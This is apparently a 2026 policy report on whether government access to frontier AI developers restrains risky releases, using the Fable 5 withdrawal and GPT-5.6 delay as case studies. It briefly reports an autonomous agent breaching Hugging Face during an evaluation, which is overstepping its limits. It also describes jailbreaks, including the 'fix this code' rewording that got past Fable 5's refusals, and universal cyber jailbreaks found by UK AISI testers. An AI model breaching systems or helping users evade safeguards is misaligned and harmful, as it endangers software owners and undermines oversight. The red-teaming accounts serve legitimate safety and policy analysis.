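# Whether government access to AI developers restrains risky releases when binding rules are weak

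## The question and the argument for access

Government access to AI developers is regular contact through which officials learn about a company's models and plans. It includes meetings, documents and hands-on testing of unreleased models. Such contact has grown in the United States and the United Kingdom since 2023, but neither country has passed a national law requiring an authority to approve new models before release. Without such a law, it matters in practice whether the contact stops or changes dangerous releases. This question is hard to answer because the officials usually know less about the technology than the company does.

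This report concerns frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Five of them (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) have testing agreements with the US government, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Which systems count as frontier depends partly on how a law defines them. One bill, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

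### How a model reaches the public

Developers usually release a model in stages, though not every model goes through all of them. The developer's own staff use the new model first, for research, coding and tests. A small group of trusted partners, such as security firms or the operators of critical infrastructure, gets access next. Paying customers follow, through an app or an interface that lets their own software call the model, and then the general public. Some developers also publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. This makes it an open-weight model. A release that starts with selected users and widens access later is called a staged release.

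Harm can occur before a model is released. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous agent had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation involving an unreleased model. Still, as long as the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, it can watch how people use the model, close accounts, repair faults and withdraw the model altogether. It can do none of this for copies that others run after the weights are published. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, stresses that nobody can recall them once they are out. An official who objects after publication can therefore no longer ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

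A release counts as risky when the model could plausibly cause severe harm, through misuse or through its own actions, given its safeguards. Safeguards are measures meant to keep a released model from helping with dangerous tasks. They include refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down certain requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a technique, sometimes just a peculiar wording, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

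Some safeguards are harder to bypass than others. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested publicly available models in April 2024, even basic jailbreaks got past the safeguards. Its testers later reported that they could still bypass every system they tried, but that finding a universal jailbreak now took several hours instead of minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. If a tester finds a weakness like this before release, the developer can fix it. The fix helps much less with an open-weight model, because anyone with a copy can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to stop refusing.

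### The two testing bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The unit began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became CAISI early in President Trump's second term. It took its current name, CAISSI, in the autumn of 2026, after an order to drop the words "artificial intelligence" from federal usage, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The name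 CAISI remains in common use.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. At that time, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, tests leading models before and after launch, and supports companies' "safety-related decisions". In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute is a research body and has no power to block a model. techUK (2024), a trade association, explained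 that the institute intended its evaluations to give early warning of harm, not to label systems "safe" or "unsafe".

### Access, binding rules and what lies between

A binding rule is a legal duty or prohibition that applies to a release and carries a penalty. The American AI Security Act, a bill of November 2026, would impose such duties. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model for a 30-day review, extendable by another 30 days, and generally could not deploy it until they had carried out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

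Congress has not passed that bill. Binding rules are weak where developers need no authority's approval to release a frontier model and no authority has a clear power to forbid the release on safety grounds. This is true of both the UK and the United States. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order invites developers to show officials their models early but expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, according to a law firm's memorandum, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The European Union differs because its AI Act puts binding duties on providers of general-purpose models.

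When binding rules are weak, officials can still make informal requests that developers are not legally required to follow. In November 2026, for example, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and pressed both on the pace of AI progress, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Official restraint occurs when a developer delays a release, narrows access, strengthens safeguards or withdraws the model, and would not have done so without officials. Even frequent or cordial contact does not count unless it leads to such a change.

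Access often comes with other arrangements but is distinct from them. Licensing, for example, makes a release depend on permission. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three pending bills, including Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that informal contact can come close to licensing even when no statute provides for it.

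Access lets officials learn about a model themselves, ideally before release, while the developer still decides whether to release it. In an independent audit, an outside examiner takes the official's place. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a temporary task force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Incident reporting starts only after something has happened. Under Lieu's bill, developers would have to notify the Department of Homeland Security of a covered incident within 15 days. In self-regulation, the company checks itself. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary pact between the president and technology executives, relies heavily on internal monitoring teams and board committees, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in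 Official US Rebrand* (2026), although it also calls for outside assessments.

### The argument in five steps

The case for relying on access can be laid out as five claims about a risky release.

1. Officials learn of it in time.
2. They can tell it from a safe one.
3. They choose to act.
4. They can get the developer to comply.
5. The pressure reaches every developer able to make such a release.

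If all five hold, contact achieves much of what a binding rule would, and may achieve some of it better. A statute takes years to write and fixes its categories in advance, while the models change within months. British ministers initially took this view in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, holding that the state must first understand advanced AI and build its own expertise, and that regulation would follow from what it learned. A tester inside the process also sees the model while the developer can still change it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

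The lack of legal force may help with the first two steps, because a company has less reason to hide a weakness from a government body that cannot punish it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that UK AISI should remain a technical body and not become a regulator. The Commons committee wants a regulator, but it would also place that regulator outside UK AISI.

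The third step, from a technical finding to a political decision, can happen quickly. Burnham spoke with the two company heads on the same weekend that UK AISI wrote to him, warning that AI capabilities could outpace the ability to oversee and control them. He read parts of the letter aloud to members of Parliament.

On compliance, defenders of access point to leverage, meaning anything that makes a developer expect to lose by refusing. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that decline to give early access may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. The fifth step seems less far-fetched in this industry than in most, because so few companies can train a frontier model that officials can know every American developer by name.

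The sceptic replies that this argument fails if any one step does. Officials cannot judge a model they never hear of, and a correct judgement protects nobody if it is not acted on. The Commons committee makes a similar complaint about the British arrangement. It concluded that while cooperation remains voluntary, a company can keep an unreleased model from the testers, stay silent about an incident, or do nothing about a risk that it and the public body assess differently. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

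A plan that needs several steps to hold can fail often even when each step is fairly reliable. Suppose that each of the first four steps holds 80 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones have held. All four then hold for only about 41 per cent of risky releases (0.8⁴). These numbers are invented, but the same problem affects any plan with this many steps.

The second step can also fail when officials hold up a safe release. White House advisers including David Sacks have warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

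### Does one failed step break the argument?

The sceptic is right about the first four steps when officials impose restraint on a single release against the developer's wishes. The fifth step works differently. If officials persuade one company to wait and a rival makes an equivalent model available two months later, banks and hospitals have had two more months to repair their software. That delay is useful, though much less so than its supporters hoped.

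But access can also work with the developer's cooperation, because the company sometimes wants to know what is wrong. NIST named "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of its 2026 testing agreements when it announced them, Cybersecurity Dive reported. If testers find a jailbreak and the developer is glad to fix it, the official hardly has to decide anything and needs no leverage. The fix still counts as official restraint, provided the developer would not have found the hole itself. Cooperation is less likely when a repair is expensive or the two sides disagree about the danger, and the committee's complaint is strongest in those cases.

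Contact might also make developers more careful in advance. A company that expects officials to examine its model has a reason to put the model in order first, and the effect could reach releases that officials never question. A small model shows how much this can do and what it depends on. Let L be the developer's loss if officials hold up its release. Let p be the chance, as the developer sees it, that they would hold up a careless release, and r the chance that they would hold up a careful one. Extra care costs c. Then, leaving aside the company's own wish to avoid harm, the care pays for itself when

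(p − r) × L > c.

If the loss is $100 million, p is 10 per cent and r is 2 per cent, care is worth up to $8 million to the developer. Officials would miss nine careless releases in ten, which is a poor record if only interventions count, but every developer facing the same odds would still have a reason to spend money on safety. The argument therefore holds even if one of its steps often fails.

This part of the argument fails if one of its steps always fails and developers know it will. If officials never act, p is zero and developers have no incentive to take care. The second step also matters more in the model than it first appears to, because the incentive depends on the difference between p and r. If officials cannot tell a careful release from a careless one, they will hold up both equally often, and the developer will gain nothing by taking care, however much it fears them.

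There is some evidence that the industry's advisers think this way. Levi and colleagues advised developers to begin assessing their models' cyber capabilities internally before the government had finished designing its tests, and to allow for up to 30 days of government access in their release plans. Most of this advice is about preparing for the process, and it is not evidence that any company made a model safer as a result.

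Preparing for government tests can also have unhelpful effects. CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, so a developer preparing for its tests has more reason to work on those than on, say, a model's tendency to act outside its instructions. Analysts quoted in the Hindustan Times report thought that fear of an adverse finding could change how companies plan releases. Companies might, for example, keep a powerful model in internal use for longer, where outsiders see less of it.

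The precautions developers take ahead of government tests are hard to observe. If a developer strengthens its safeguards in March because it expects a test in April, and its model passes, there is no refused release or official request to record. A count of official interventions will therefore miss some of what access achieves, and we cannot tell from a clean test result whether the developer would have taken the same care if it had not expected a test.

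## June 2026: one model withdrawn by order, another delayed by request

US officials openly held back a frontier model twice in June 2026. On 12 June they barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company responded by withdrawing the models altogether. Two weeks later they asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to temporarily keep its newest model from the general public. Officials had been in regular contact with both companies beforehand, so the cases show how access works when a release worries the government. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources on the government's or the companies' side, who contradict each other on some important points.

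### The launch and withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had applied to any model. Mythos 5 had fewer, and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5's safeguards had to prevent the public from using that ability.

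According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards before the launch, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and that the government had not objected.

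Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Anthropic went further and claimed explicit approval. In the same article, administration officials complained that the company had failed to honour the 2 June executive order on early government access to models. But Anthropic launched before the review process was in place, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, so it is unclear what the company should have done to comply.

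Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already poor. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated the company a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after it refused contract terms that would have allowed all lawful uses of its models. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Anthropic was contesting the designation in court. Around the end of May, officials had also threatened the company with export controls. The White House told Axios that Anthropic had made Mythos available to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said that the customer was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without needing a threat.

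On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to warn that users could jailbreak the new models. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, which made the warning more surprising and perhaps more credible. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. It remains unclear why Amazon ran its tests, though Nolan cites a Politico report in which an unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

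The accounts of Friday 12 June differ. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. The Decoder places the 90 minutes after the formal order. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

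Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm, less than five hours later. The informal requests, however long they lasted, had not persuaded the company to withdraw the model.

### Why an order about foreign nationals affected everyone

The Commerce Department's directive barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models. It did not formally restrict American users. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explains that US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a noncitizen as an export, even when that person is in the country. The order therefore covered foreign customers, noncitizens working for American customers, and many of Anthropic's staff. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

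Checking people at login might not have been enough, because many customers use a model through their own software, where requests may come from a coding tool or an autonomous agent that many employees share. Companies may have to control this indirect use too, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm described the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

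Officials may not have minded that the order reached so far. According to the Anthropic source, they had already told the company that afternoon to take both models down, including for Americans. The export power covered only foreigners, but in practice it got officials the full withdrawal they had asked for. It also cut off people who were not suspected of anything. Axios noted that Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out. Nolan quotes a British member of Parliament who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5.

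### Whether the jailbreak was dangerous

Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities and asked it to review the code for security issues, but it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it produced patches. They then turned its output by hand into scripts that could test the patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to find flaws in someone else's software. Kahn took this description from a review by Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case the model also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

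Anthropic's main reply was that an attacker gained nothing new from this. It tested weaker models on the same material and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the withdrawal did little to hinder an attacker, who could have switched to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic kept selling throughout.

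Moussouris reached a similar conclusion, telling Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the research report because the researchers had asked the kind of question that people defending software ask every day. Anthropic had asked her to carry out the review, so it is not fully independent evidence. About 100 cybersecurity professionals, including Moussouris, argued in an open letter that models in this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, and that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers.

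The administration never set out its evidence in comparable detail. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence and that officials had given no specifics in their letter. An administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set, a claim more about the underlying model than the jailbreak. The government also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique, according to a Semafor report that Nolan cites, though Semafor could not establish how officials came to suspect this. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

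A source familiar with the government's thinking also told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the problem or pausing access. This complaint may well explain why officials acted as they did, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the model was.

The public evidence favors Anthropic's technical argument, although most of the tests were its own. Officials did not have this evidence on the Thursday night. They had a warning from a company with a financial stake in Anthropic's success, about a model that Anthropic itself considered uniquely attractive to malicious actors. Taking the model offline for a few days to check the warning would have been defensible. Keeping the controls in place for 18 days is harder to justify as a precaution, because Anthropic was already pointing to GPT-5.5 on the day of the order and officials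 could have tested that claim quickly.

### The terms of return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because only approved organisations could use it.

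The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Techopedia reports that CAISI also verified the 99 per cent figure, but Anthropic does not claim this. If Anthropic's account of CAISI's findings is accurate, the government's own testers did not share the alarm that led to the order.

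The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the weakness and that trying would only make the model less useful for defence. She seems to have been wrong that the technique could not be stopped, but right that stopping it would inconvenience ordinary programmers.

It is also doubtful that the classifier adds much safety. When it blocks a request, the system sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic's own tests showed could find the same vulnerabilities.

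Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It would give designated officials earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and assign staff to work with the evaluators. It would quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it built in response. It would set up joint research teams and provide computing power for government tests. It would also work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry. The company said the commitments partly reflected work it was already doing, so we cannot count all of them as concessions.

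No statute required Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's approval before the release, but he described the two weeks of work as an effort to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). When Anthropic complied with the order, it had said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

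The company also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many different offensive tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone can obtain it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same, but fairly high on the last two because it needed only three ordinary words. This helps explain the quarrel over Fable 5, since people could find the report alarming or trivial depending on whether they cared more about how easy the safeguard was to get around or about what an attacker gained.

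### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna. The company had been previewing the models with the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed them at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

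Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a few government-approved partners. A source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Gold's source in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* said OpenAI shared this view of the model. On 24 June, Altman also discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to ensure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Axios described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

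OpenAI agreed. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, The Information reported. The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies. In public, OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, telling Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it shared names and the government gave feedback. The two descriptions would differ in practice only if officials objected to a name, and neither account mentions an objection.

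OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he did not like the government picking the customers, TechCentral reported. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, saw the process as an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules and no firm limits on state power.

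CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to take part. A source told Axios that the administration had agreed to a broad launch by 7 July (*Scoop*, 2026), and OpenAI released all three models to the public on 9 July. If the company would otherwise have released them to everyone on 26 June, the request delayed the public release by 13 days. The delay may have been shorter, since OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the launch.

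### Whether the review changed more than the date

Altman called the government's technical capabilities impressive and said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Readers can partly check the claim about changes because OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's risks and safeguards, at the start of the preview and another at the public launch.

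OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), from June, and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, share much of their content. They give identical scores for how safely the models respond to dangerous biology requests, so either the models did not change in this respect or OpenAI did not repeat the test. Both also describe an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 hours of processor time. The best attack it found succeeded in 10 per cent of tasks at first and in none after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. The June card already included this improvement, so it cannot have come from the tests during the preview.

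The cards also give figures for the monitor, the automated system that scans conversations and blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI measured the monitor's recall, the share of high-risk test cases it catches.

| Recall on OpenAI's test set | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Cybersecurity, prompts | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Cybersecurity, generated answers | 81.0% | 79.8% |
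| Biology, overall | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The monitor caught somewhat more dangerous cyber prompts in July but slightly fewer cases overall, so the figures show no sign of a general improvement during the preview.

Other parts of the July card are new. OpenAI wrote that it was taking a more conservative approach and that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. It accepted that this would hinder some harmless users and let them retry their prompts on less capable models. OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards during the preview, which would fit Altman's remark. But it compared Sol with older models, so the safeguards may have been just as strict on 26 June.

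The July card also has a new section on safeguard tests by UK AISI. UK AISI reported jailbreaks after each round of testing, and OpenAI improved the system before the next round. In every round, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Before the launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

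These repairs are the clearest documented change to GPT-5.6 that involved officials, though OpenAI might have found some of the same flaws without help. The officials were British, while American officials had asked for the delay. OpenAI gave no dates for the rounds, so some may have come before the White House's request. The card has no corresponding section on CAISI's tests.

Some improvements would probably have happened anyway. Four private testing organisations had been attacking the safeguards since 3 June, and OpenAI fixed what they found before the public launch. The delay gave the testers extra time. IT Brief UK reported that at the launch OpenAI also announced further limits on access for high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions. These would have suited an administration worried about Chinese access, but the article does not connect them with the review.

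The review therefore probably changed the safeguards, though most of Altman's "many changes" remain publicly unexplained. There is little evidence that the review changed the underlying models.

### The two cases on the five steps

Officials knew Fable 5's launch date in advance and had tested its safeguards, and they had a month's notice of GPT-5.6. But they learned of the jailbreak that concerned them from Amazon, two days after Fable 5's public release. Politico's source claimed that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. If so, officials deserve some credit for having contacts beyond the developer; otherwise, they were lucky that Amazon told them.

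It is much less clear that the government could tell a risky release from a safe one. It forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak, although no tester had found a universal one. It then cleared GPT-5.6, even though UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round and expected more. Both companies treat universal jailbreaks as especially serious, and by that measure the government was harsher on the model with the better record.

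This comparison is somewhat unfair to the officials. UK AISI could see the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor, the exact wording of its policies and live feedback from its classifiers, none of which a real attacker would have. Anthropic did not say how much its own testers could see. The models may also differ in what they can do once someone has broken their safeguards. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help, while Mythos, according to Kahn, was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises. Officials might have had good reasons for treating the two models differently, but they did not publish criteria that would let anyone check.

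The lack of criteria weakens the incentive to take care. A developer comparing the two outcomes could not easily tell which safeguards the government would reward, and might conclude that manners matter most. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if perfect safeguards proved impossible, the solution for Anthropic might be an "attitude fix".

Officials chose to act quickly in both cases. After Amazon's warning, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, called a meeting of senior White House officials, and the order followed within about a day. With GPT-5.6 they acted before the launch, which was less disruptive because no member of the public yet depended on the model.

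Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, but did when they ordered it to. OpenAI accepted a request. Officials wanted different things from the two companies, so these responses don't show that requests work with cooperative companies and orders with stubborn ones. Anthropic had to take a product away from what it described as hundreds of millions of people, because of evidence it considered trivial, while OpenAI had to wait about two weeks before a launch.

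The government pressured only one developer at a time. That may be reasonable if, as the administration official claimed, no other model on the market matched Mythos in June. But Anthropic's tests found that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce Amazon's results, and the order did not restrict Kimi. Axios noted that Meta and SpaceXAI also released updated models in the week GPT-5.6 became public.

### Whether OpenAI agreed because of the order

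OpenAI agreed to the request less than two weeks after officials had forced its main rival, Anthropic, to switch off its best models. If OpenAI agreed because it feared the same treatment, then the order against Anthropic also contributed to the delay of GPT-5.6, and the delay is not really an example of an informal request working alone.

Some evidence supports this reading. A person familiar with the Anthropic case had told Axios in June that companies would no longer "screw with the White House". An official had said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and the administration and OpenAI both placed GPT-5.6 at that level. Techopedia says Lutnick reportedly warned Altman against a public release without prior approval, though this is weaker evidence than the accounts from people involved.

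Altman's explanation also points this way. He told staff that a limited preview was the best path to releasing the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information. OpenAI needed no licence to launch the model publicly on 26 June, so a preview could be the faster path only if Altman expected a refusal to bring trouble of some kind, such as the order that had just made Anthropic withdraw a model. He might also just have wanted to keep officials' goodwill while they designed the permanent process.

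OpenAI, however, was already cooperating before 12 June. It had shown officials the model, and a source told Axios that it had been working with them on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI also had its own reasons to go slowly. It wrote that it was phasing the release partly because benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model. The Decoder cited a report that the government was unlikely to extend the export restriction to other AI companies, which would have reduced the threat to OpenAI.

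The order seems to have affected the terms of the release more than the decision to go slowly. According to Axios, OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected to start with only about 20 partners or to need the government's approval for each customer. Without the order, it would probably still have agreed to some kind of preview, but it is much less likely that it would have let officials approve its customers.

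OpenAI's launch plan from early June would help to settle the matter. If the plan already called for a small group of government-approved customers, the order made little difference. If it called for a wider preview run by OpenAI itself, the gap between the plan and the actual launch would show roughly how much the company gave up after 12 June. The gap would not show whether OpenAI did so out of fear or because officials persuaded it that the model was dangerous. Notes of the calls with Lutnick and the two White House offices would be more direct evidence, especially if anyone mentioned export controls. Without such notes, we would have to wait for another developer to refuse a similar request and see whether the government allowed the release.

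## Telling official restraint from a company's own caution

A developer that delays or narrows a release may be responding to officials, its own test results, a shortage of computing power, or several of these at once. The officials' effect is the difference between the actual release and the one the company would have made if they had said nothing, including which version it released, with what safeguards, to whom and when. If the company would have delayed the release just as long anyway, the delay doesn't count as official restraint, even if officials asked for it.

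The comparison has to include who gets the model, because there are usually options between full release and withholding it entirely. For example, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the export order of June 2026, the companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access to an early preview of Mythos, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access.

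"If officials had said nothing" can mean that officials were silent about a release the company still expected them to look at, or that they took no interest in AI at all. Suppose a company would launch on 1 March if no government were interested. Because it expects a government test, it spends two more weeks on safeguards and plans for 15 March. After the test, officials ask for another week, and it launches on 22 March. The request delayed the launch by 7 days, but government access as a whole delayed it by 21. An outsider who learns only of the request will credit officials with a third of the delay they caused.

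### Why the answer is usually hidden

Developers that let officials in are often the ones that would have been careful anyway. Suppose that cautious developers delay 70 per cent of their risky releases, that other developers delay 10 per cent, and that officials influence neither group. Suppose also that nine in ten developers with government access are cautious, compared with two in ten of those without it, and that every developer makes the same number of risky releases. Developers with access will then delay 64 per cent of their risky releases and the rest 22 per cent, a nearly threefold difference that is due entirely to the larger share of cautious developers among those with access.

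The opposite bias is also possible. Officials pay most attention to companies that alarm them. If those companies are unusually careless, access may look useless even where it helps.

Companies and officials also settle many changes in private. When the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the company's work with officials on the risks. ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), a Reuters story, noted that it was not immediately clear which safeguards the company had adopted. An outsider could not have known then whether officials had obtained a better safeguard or merely approved one that Anthropic was already building.

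Officials and companies also both have reason to claim credit for restraint, since it makes them look effective or responsible. Companies sometimes credit the government instead, as OpenAI publicly did for the GPT-5.6 delay, but OpenAI disliked that arrangement and so had a reason to say it was the government's idea. Such statements are more convincing when they go against the speaker's interests, for instance when a company that advertises its own caution admits that officials made it wait.

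### Mythos Preview: a limited launch and a disputed expansion

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, on 7 April 2026 and did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners and says over 40 other organisations received access.

According to Anthropic's system card for the model, staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure that it would not damage the company's own systems. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic wrote that it limited the release because of these findings, so that defenders could use the model first. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, did not require the limit.

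The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that government organisations were among the model's outside testers, and that Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department and CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, before the announcement. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Limits Release of New AI Model Over Cyber Concerns* also reports discussions between the company and US officials about the model's cyber capabilities. But there is no known request from officials to keep the model from the public. David Sacks and other White House advisers speculated that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more users. They would have had little reason to offer this explanation if they believed the administration had secured the limit. The initial restriction therefore looks like the company's own choice, made for safety, for lack of computing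 power, or both.

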